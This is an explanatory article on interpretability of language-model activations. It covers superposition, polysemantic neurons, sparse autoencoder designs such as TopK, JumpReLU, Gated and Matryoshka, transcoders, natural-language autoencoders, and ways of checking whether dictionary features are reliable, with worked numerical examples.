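# Representing neural network features: sparse dictionaries and natural-language descriptions

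## Activations, features and two ways to write them down

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they arrive at their outputs. Much current work studies large language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. These models process text through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a vector for each token, called an activation. The vector is an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long. Later layers compute with it directly, but a person cannot tell what it represents just by looking at the numbers.

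Researchers have two main ways to write an activation in a form people can work with. One is a short list of learned features from a large dictionary of directions, with a number for the strength of each feature. The other is a passage of prose that a second language model writes with the activation as input.

Nearly all of these language models are transformers, and the activation under study is often the one in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. For one token at layer ℓ:

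h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information in the token's own vector. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this vector out as a sum from the first layer. The sum contains the token's initial embedding plus the output of every component up to that point.

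### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each MLP contains another, usually longer vector, whose entries researchers call neurons. A neuron is arguably a natural unit, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The residual stream has no such privileged axes, because one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

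Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one unrelated concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A neuron in the image-recognition model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To call a neuron polysemantic, Barez and colleagues also require that changing its value shifts the model's behaviour on each of the concepts.

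The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so any extra features must lie at other angles, and each neuron then helps represent several features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained one network to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it represented more than two, even though their directions overlapped.

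An example with five features in two dimensions shows why rarity matters. Their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, a measurement along a neighbouring direction gives a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31. The network can remove this by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, each reads about 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads about 0.62. This confusion is rare if such pairs seldom occur together.

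Researchers have not settled whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Bricken and colleagues gave an example in which a polysemantic neuron produces a lower loss than a monosemantic one, even without superposition. Four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Some apparent polysemanticity also comes from shared word forms. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared models from 110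 million to 70 billion parameters and found more overlap between two senses of one word, such as "bank", than between different words with the same meaning.

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a broader challenge in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". According to IBTimes UK's summary, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour and also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he found one main job for about 90% of neuron poles, a pole being the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata managed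 to interpret in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. In GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Neurons have also done better than expected at explaining a model's grammatical choices. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for small sets of units that reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough, so the neuron circuits were roughly as compact as circuits built from dictionary units.

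There is still a case for dictionaries. Barez and colleagues, who still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, note that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. A dictionary that works well is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

### Activations as sums of features

Dictionaries lean more heavily on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

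x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1) and fᵢ is its strength. In the usual form, the strengths are never negative, and almost all of them are zero on any given input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an exact version without the offset, in which x denotes the input and the activation equals Az(x) for every x. The columns of the matrix A are the directions, and z(x) is a list of strengths with at most K non-zero entries.

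The formula is written in terms of features, but a trained dictionary contains only the units it has learned. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, call these units latents and keep "feature" for a concept that the model really operates on, since a latent may or may not match one. As an invented example, suppose that a model's activation after reading the first line of a rhyming couplet is (3.0, 5.2, 3.0, 1.6), that three of a dictionary's latents are active on it, and that the offset is zero.

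| Latent | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| rhyming verse | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 |
| rabbit | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| end of a line | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 |

Multiplying each direction by its strength gives (3, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0, 1.6), and these add up to the activation.

Recovering the strengths from the activation takes more care. Projecting the activation onto the "rhyming verse" direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, gives 5.96 instead of 5 because the directions for verse and for the end of a line overlap. In this small example an exact measurement exists, because only "rhyming verse" affects the first entry, and 3.0 divided by 0.6 is 5. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates the assumption that features add up as directions (linear representation) from the assumption that a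 linear measurement can recover each strength (linear accessibility). When features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear measurements can be exact for all of them at once, so recovery has to rely on most strengths being zero.

How far the linear representation hypothesis holds in real networks is an empirical question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Circular representations of the days of the week are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because a result for one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or models. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how a researcher defines it. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear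 probes (simple readouts) distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my" discs from "yours" with 99%.

Latents that each look meaningful may also fail to combine as the formula suggests. Bolik and colleagues put adjectives in front of nouns and found that some of the noun's latents switched off. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect "yellow" to add latents without removing those for "shovel". The sum is still a workable approximation, but treating the active latents as a list of separate parts will sometimes lead to errors.

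### One activation, written twice

The invented activation can be written as the list "rhyming verse 5, rabbit 3, end of a line 2" or as a sentence such as "A line of playful verse has just ended, and the next line will probably rhyme on 'rabbit'."

Anyone who has the dictionary can rebuild the four numbers from the list by multiplying and adding. The sentence gives no recipe of that kind, and turning it back into numbers takes another trained model. It also has no strengths in it: the same words would do if "rabbit" stood at 4. On the other hand, the sentence places the rabbit in a line that does not exist yet, whereas the list would look the same if the poem had already mentioned one. (Some dictionary might of course contain a latent for "planned rhyme", but the list can only use what its dictionary happens to have.)

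This example is based on a real case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training pairs of language models in which a verbalizer turns an activation into text and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The verbalizer turned the activation at the line break, before the model had written its second line, into several paragraphs about humorous verse and a likely rhyme on "rabbit". When the researchers edited the text to be about a mouse and used the change to adjust the model's activation, the rhyme moved away from "rabbit" in about half of the attempts. But the original text also quoted a line about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Such unsupported claims,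 called confabulations, are a hazard of free text.

### Labels and activation descriptions

The dictionary's list also uses words, because a latent is only a direction and a person or a model has given it a name such as "rabbit". This name, called a label, describes one latent and should hold over all inputs. An activation description covers one activation, at one layer and one token of one text, and may mention anything the activation contains.

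Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and their labels, lists one latent in a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with the label "lens". A second labelling method produced a longer description, that the latent fires on technical terms for camera equipment, most strongly on "lens" and related words such as "aperture". Both are general claims, which one can test by running many texts through the model and seeing where the latent fires. When the model processes "she dropped the lens in the river", the label is still "lens", but a description of the activation at the last word might mention an accident, water or a woman who has lost something. One would have to test those claims against this sentence and this activation.

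Labels for latents and descriptions of activations are easy to confuse because both are called "explanations". Neuronpedia uses the word for its labels, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it for what their verbalizer writes. A list of labelled latents can also look like a description of the activation, although whoever wrote the labels never saw that activation. A wrong label misleads readers about every activation where its latent is active, rather than about just one, as a wrong description does.

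### What a representation can be asked for

Someone who rewrites an activation may want to be able to rebuild the original numbers from the new version, or to see how strongly each feature is present. They may also want to preserve distances and shapes, so that activations that were close together or along a curve stay that way. Or they may want a person who reads the new version to form true beliefs about what the activation contains. A rewrite can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. For example, the sentence about the rabbit is easy to read but doesn't give the strength of any feature.

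Rebuilding has a standard score, the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

Suppose two activations are the single numbers 1 and 3, and their reconstructions are 1.5 and 2.5. The mean of the activations is 2 and each is 1 away from it, so the denominator is 1. Each reconstruction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25 and the FVE is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the mean both times scores 0, and anything less accurate than that scores below 0. For longer vectors, the calculation is the same, with squared differences summed over all entries.

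The reconstructions 0.5 and 3.5 would also score 0.75, and so would 1.5 and 3.5. The original values are 2 apart, but the gap is 1 in the first reconstruction, 3 in the second and 2 in the third. FVE therefore measures the average size of the errors, but not how they affect strengths and distances. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They also point out that the reconstruction objective itself does not require the text to be readable by humans, or even to be related to what the activation contains.

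## Encoding an activation with a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation and computes strengths for all the latents in the dictionary, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents and their strengths. Researchers train both parts together on a large collection of activations, so nobody has to decide in advance which features to look for.

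In the version that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, the encoder is

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder, which is the same weighted sum of directions as before in matrix form, is

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is the list of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the weights for measuring one latent, and each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The b terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower this loss:

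L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The L1 norm ‖f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and the constant λ sets its weight in the loss. Researchers keep every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

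The number of active latents, called L0, would be a more natural penalty, but it changes in whole-number jumps, and gradient descent, the usual training method, needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The L1 penalty is a substitute that works with gradient descent, but it has side effects on the latents' strengths.

### From sparse coding to million-latent dictionaries

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) begins its short history of sparse coding with Mallat and Zhang, who in 1993 described signals using a few elements from a dictionary with more directions than the signal had dimensions. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned such a dictionary from patches of natural photographs, and its directions resembled the edges and bars that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to. Researchers later combined sparse coding with autoencoders, and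 by 2021 some were applying it to transformers.

In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. showed that SAEs could find interpretable latents in language models. Bricken et al. trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer model.

Dictionaries grew quickly after that. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Only 12 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary worked. The rest were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens. In the GPT-4 dictionary only 7% were dead, leaving about 15 million working latents.

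Even a dictionary of that size loses a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of latents and the number active at once. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an FVE of about 0.61 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents and about 0.77 for one of 16 million. The error in the formula has a floor, so with 128 active latents the FVE would not rise much above 0.82 however large the dictionary. These figures extrapolate a fitted curve, but they suggest that size alone won't remove the error. Gao and colleagues mention unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason.

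Open dictionaries are smaller, and the widest in the main releases of 2025 and 2026 have about a million latents. These belong to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The million-latent SAEs cover the residual stream at four layers of each model, while every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemma Scope 2 the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with more than a trillion trained parameters.

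*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains dictionaries for seven models, with up to 128,000 latents each. Another Alibaba group released dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents for chat versions of Qwen3, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The "millions" in such titles come from adding up the latents in many separate dictionaries. *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, has 256 SAEs with at least 32,000 latents each, or at least 8 million in total. Other releases stand out for the size of the model they cover, such as Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers a model with 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Gemma 3.

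### Collecting activations and choosing a layer

To train a dictionary, researchers first run the language model over a large amount of text and record its activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. Storage becomes a problem at this scale. Gemma Scope 2, for example, needed about 110 petabytes.

A dictionary can only learn features that occur in its training text. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall et al. had the models answer questions that people had asked chatbots, then continued training the existing dictionaries on the resulting activations. He et al. also studied chat models, but trained their dictionaries on educational web pages that anyone can download. This makes their work easier to reproduce, but web pages contain few conversations of the kind that chat models mostly handle.

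Before training, researchers usually rescale the activations, and how they do it affects what a strength means. McDougall and colleagues divide all the activations at a given layer by the same number and undo this after training, so the strengths are in the model's own units. Gao and colleagues scale each activation separately to length 1. Two activations that point the same way then get the same code whatever their original lengths, and rebuilding the original requires storing its length separately. The Qwen-Scope team left out activations so large that they would dominate training. Many of these came from the first token of a text, so the dictionaries may be unreliable there.

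A standard SAE covers one layer of one model. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Open releases usually cover every layer, and some have separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. SAEs work better at some layers than others. When He and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen3-1.7B with reconstructions, the model kept most of its performance with replacements in the first two layers, did markedly worse with layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and did gradually better with deeper layers.

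The number of latents is usually a multiple of the activation's length, often 16 times that length. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, Qwen-Scope's dictionaries have about 65,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on a token. The encoder and decoder for one layer have about 540 million weights, and a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model.

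Reconstruction gets easier as the dictionary gains latents or as more of them are active at once, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but we would learn nothing from it about how activations are related.

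Many latents can die during training, up to 90% in Gao and colleagues' experiments when they took no precautions. They prevented most of this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the working latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

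After training, one computes the strengths for a new activation by subtracting the offset from it, multiplying the result by the encoder matrix, adding the encoder's own offset, and setting negative values to zero.

### Why the sparser code has the lower loss

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can often represent the same activation exactly in several ways. Suppose latent A has direction (1, 0), latent B has direction (0, 1) and latent C has direction (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary can represent the activation (3.6, 4.8) with A at 3.6 and B at 4.8, or with C alone at 6, since 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). Combinations of these two encodings are also possible.

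| Code | Active latents (L0) | Sum of strengths (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| A 3.6, B 4.8 | 2 | 8.4 |
| A 1.8, B 2.4, C 3 | 3 | 7.2 |
| C 6 | 1 | 6 |

All three codes reconstruct the activation exactly, so they differ only in their penalty, which is lowest for the code that uses only C. Each unit of strength on C replaces 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B, which lowers the sum of strengths by 0.4. C runs straight from the origin to the activation, while A and B follow two sides of a right-angled triangle. No exact code can have a lower sum than C's, because a straight line is the shortest path.

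The sparser code may still be the wrong description. Suppose A stands for "red" and B for "triangle", and the model represents them separately. If red triangles are common in the training text, the dictionary can lower its loss by learning a latent C for the combination, and the list will then contain neither "red" nor "triangle". Researchers have produced these false combinations in small artificial models. McDougall and colleagues list as open questions whether such combinations also occur in SAEs for language models and how to prevent them.

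### Why L1 strengths come out too small

Even when the right latent is active, the L1 penalty makes its strength inexact. Suppose that only C is active, that its true strength is 6, and that the encoder assigns it strength a. Since C's direction has length 1, the squared error is (6 − a)². With λ = 1, the loss is

L(a) = (6 − a)² + a

The derivative of the loss (6 − a)² + a with respect to the strength a is −2(6 − a) + 1, which is zero at a = 5.5. There the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 5.5, for a total of 5.75. At the correct strength, a = 6, the squared error is zero but the penalty is 6. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the strength too small, an effect called shrinkage.

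For a single latent, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every strength above λ/2 and sets smaller ones to zero. Weak features therefore lose proportionally more. With λ = 1, true strengths of 6 and 1 become 5.5 and 0.5, so a ratio of 6 to 1 becomes 11 to 1.

In a real SAE, many latents overlap and the directions change during training, so the loss in strength isn't a fixed λ/2. Gao and colleagues measured the loss by freezing a trained decoder, keeping the same latents active, and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder produced.

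The L1 penalty makes strengths too small. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested whether scaling the strengths back up would help. They froze a trained SAE and learned a correction for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved the reconstructions only a little, probably because the penalty had also worsened the encoder weights and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

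### Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries

Newer designs separate two questions that the original encoder answers with a single number: whether a latent is active, and how strong it is. Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, have a separate calculation for each:

f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The expression in square brackets is a gate that gives 1 for each latent that passes and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not push the strengths towards zero. W_mag is W_gate with each row rescaled, which reduces the number of weights.

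In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and the latents' strengths showed almost no shrinkage. Human raters who didn't know which design a latent came from found latents from both designs about equally interpretable. Gated SAEs do need a more complicated loss. Because a yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, the penalty acts on the gate's values before they become 0 or 1, and an extra term trains those values to reconstruct the activation too. Each training step therefore takes about 50% more compute, but total training time usually rises by less because much of that time is spent producing the activations.

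TopK SAEs do without a penalty altogether:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and b_pre is the offset called b_dec above. The loss is just the squared error, plus any extra term used to reduce dead latents. In the example, the loss becomes (6 − a)², which is lowest at a = 6. When Gao and colleagues repeated their test on TopK SAEs, the best strengths were no longer higher on average than the encoder's. The researcher also sets the number of active latents directly instead of trying different values of λ. But every token gets exactly k active latents, though a comma may need fewer than 50 and a technical term more. Gao and colleagues think this fixed number is probably a weakness.

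BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, fixes only the average number of latents per activation. It pools the scores from a batch of activations and keeps the largest. For example, if k is 2 and a batch contains one token with scores of 6, 5, 4 and 1 and another with 3, 0.5 and 0.2, TopK keeps 6 and 5 for the first token and 3 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The drawback is that a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. To encode a single activation after training, researchers instead keep the scores above a fixed threshold, so the dictionary works slightly differently in use than it did in training.

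JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold from the start, with a separate value θ for each latent:

f(x) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise, where z = W_enc x + b_enc

With a threshold of 2, a score of 6 stays 6 and a score of 1.5 becomes 0. (ReLU with a larger negative offset would also remove the 1.5, but it would lower the 6 as well.) The loss uses L0 itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

A latent with a strength of 6 adds the same penalty as one with a strength of 3, so the penalty doesn't push either to shrink. The number of active latents can also vary from token to token. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually doesn't change the number of active latents, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers replace it with an estimate, whose quality depends on a further setting. Because of the thresholds, a zero can also mean that a feature is weak rather than absent.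 In this example, a score of 1.99 becomes 0 while a score of 2.01 is kept.

Although their equations look different, a Gated SAE with shared weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues show. No design is clearly best. TopK did best overall in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, while McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as slightly better than the alternatives. Both teams were judging methods that they or their colleagues had developed. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, and He and colleagues use JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about basic research into new designs than about using the dictionaries on real problems.

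Even without shrinkage, a latent's strength is not an exact measurement of the model, because it depends on the decoder direction and on which other latents are active, and retraining from a different random start can produce different latents. A strength of 6 on C means that C contributes 6 units to this dictionary's reconstruction.

### What a single pass can miss

An SAE's encoder computes all the strengths at once, with one matrix multiplication and a simple rule. A slower search might find a better code for the same dictionary. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder is trained once to approximate the search and then gives a quick answer for every later activation.

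The three latents A, B and C show why the gap exists. An ideal encoder would use only A for (5, 0), only B for (0, 5) and only C for (3, 4). If a ReLU encoder computes C's strength with weights (u, v), it needs 0.6u + 0.8v = 1 and no offset to give the right strength t for every activation (0.6t, 0.8t). At least one of u and v must then be positive. C also switches on for (5, 0) if u is positive and for (0, 5) if v is positive, so no choice of weights works for all three activations. A JumpReLU threshold can keep C off in these cases only while the activation is small, because a strong enough activation will push the score above any fixed threshold.

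TopK can avoid this problem because it keeps only the k latents with the highest scores. If the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and k is 1, the right latent always has the highest score. But if k is 2, the activation (3.6, 4.8) produces scores of 3.6 for A, 4.8 for B and 6 for C, so the encoder keeps both B and C. The reconstruction is then (3.6, 9.6), which is twice the correct value along the second axis. Training would adjust the weights to reduce such errors, but each score would still be a single linear measurement.

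Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang used in 1993, picks one direction at a time. It starts with C, which has the highest score, 6, and subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation. Nothing is left, so it stops with the correct code. This greedy search can make mistakes in harder cases. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Gao and colleagues measured part of the gap. They kept the active latents fixed and found better strengths for them, which noticeably improved the reconstructions of both L1 and TopK dictionaries. So even without systematic shrinkage, the encoder's strengths were not the best available. The full gap is probably larger, because the test leaves out any improvement from choosing different latents.

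Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but preferred the weaker SAE encoder. They worried that the classical algorithms might be "too strong" and find features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder resembles one MLP layer, so the model could plausibly recover the same information. This argument is partly convincing, but a language model usually has many layers after the one under study, and together they may recover more than a single encoder pass can. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the encoder also gives an explicit formula for how each latent depends on the activation. Researchers need such formulas to trace how one latent leads to another.

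### Dictionaries that reconstruct something else

Some dictionaries keep this basic design but change the reconstruction task. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs the same activation several times, using more of its dictionary each time. For example, it might use the first 1,000 latents, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000. Its loss adds up the errors from these reconstructions. The early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which encourages them to represent broad features. In an ordinary wide dictionary, narrow latents can take over part of a broad latent's role, a problem called absorption. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which helps SAEs detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether the method solves the related problem of broad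 features splitting into several narrow ones.

Researchers can also train an SAE end to end, by inserting its reconstructions into the language model and penalising changes in the model's predictions. A small error that affects the next-token prediction then counts for more than a large one that doesn't. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, in a short extra phase after ordinary training.

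A transcoder reconstructs a calculation instead of a state. It reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The strengths are still computed from x, but the decoder directions now add up to what the MLP writes into the residual stream. A strength of 6 therefore measures how much a latent contributes to that output, but the same feature may already have been present in the input.

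Transcoders are useful for tracing a computation through a model's layers. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is proportional to the first latent's strength. A skip transcoder adds a term, W_skip x, for the part of the MLP's computation that a linear map can handle, so the latents only have to capture the rest. This lowered the reconstruction error in McDougall and colleagues' tests.

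Features can also spread over several layers, and separate SAEs may then learn the same feature again at each layer. A crosscoder joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and learns a shared set of latents. Each latent has one strength and a separate decoder direction for each layer it helps reconstruct. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders that cover four layers of each model, from 25% to 85% of the way through. In these crosscoders, each latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

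A cross-layer transcoder combines both ideas. Its latents are computed from the inputs to the MLPs and help predict the outputs of MLPs across the model. McDougall and colleagues found that, for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, maps of a computation built with cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents and connections than maps built with single-layer transcoders. But cross-layer transcoders need a decoder for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. Gemma Scope 2 has them only for its two smallest models.

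## Checking that a dictionary's features are reliable

A dictionary assigns every latent an exact strength on every activation, whether or not the latent corresponds to anything in the model. A strength of 6 on a "rabbit" latent means little if the latent disappears when someone retrains the dictionary, or if it stays at zero on some mentions of rabbits. Researchers therefore check how much of the activation a dictionary reconstructs, whether a second training run finds the same latents, whether each latent covers its whole concept, and whether the dictionary does better than one made partly of random numbers.

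### What the reconstruction leaves out

Besides the FVE, researchers often report loss recovered, which measures how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's usual loss, H* is its loss with reconstructions in place of activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 10, the score is 7.7/8, or about 0.96. This sounds nearly perfect, but only because zeroing the activations does so much damage. For a language model, going from 2.0 to 2.3 is a large step backwards.

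Some researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild "dark matter". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues suggested some of this error may be noise, but that Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of it. At least part of the error is therefore probably systematic. For example, an encoder that made every feature's strength a tenth too small would leave an error pointing roughly the same way as the activation.

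Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the true features. They used artificial activations, each a 100-entry vector made by adding about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. A feature counted as found if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

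In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs then had an FVE of 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. This was a hard test, with only five dimensions per active feature, compared with about 41 per active latent in a Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-8B with 100 active latents. Still, TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so at least that version was solvable, and the other designs' failure did not show in their FVE.

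### Very large activations

Massive activations can also make the FVE misleading. These are unusually large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text, and they can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction.

A dictionary can have a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) while missing much of the variance outside one dominant direction. If 99% of the variance lies along that direction, and the dictionary reconstructs this part perfectly but only half of the rest, its FVE is 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. More generally, if w is the share of variance along the dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction well, the unexplained fraction outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained fraction. Delisle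 and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 0.9996 but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across their models, dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of this variance unexplained, which was less than with 64 perpendicular directions from principal component analysis, a standard method.

Delisle and Tan also compared the overall unexplained fraction with the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction in published dictionaries. The two were nearly equal in Llama Scope and the original Gemma Scope. The fraction outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall one in Gemma Scope 2, and almost 100 times as large in Qwen-Scope. This comparison is a little unfair to Qwen-Scope, because the Qwen team left extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan excluded the largest 0.8% or so of activations at early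 and middle layers, the gap almost disappeared.

### Whether retraining finds the same latents

Dictionary training starts from random weights set by a seed. If a latent corresponds to a real feature of the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with a different seed. Researchers usually count two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so they would rarely meet this threshold.

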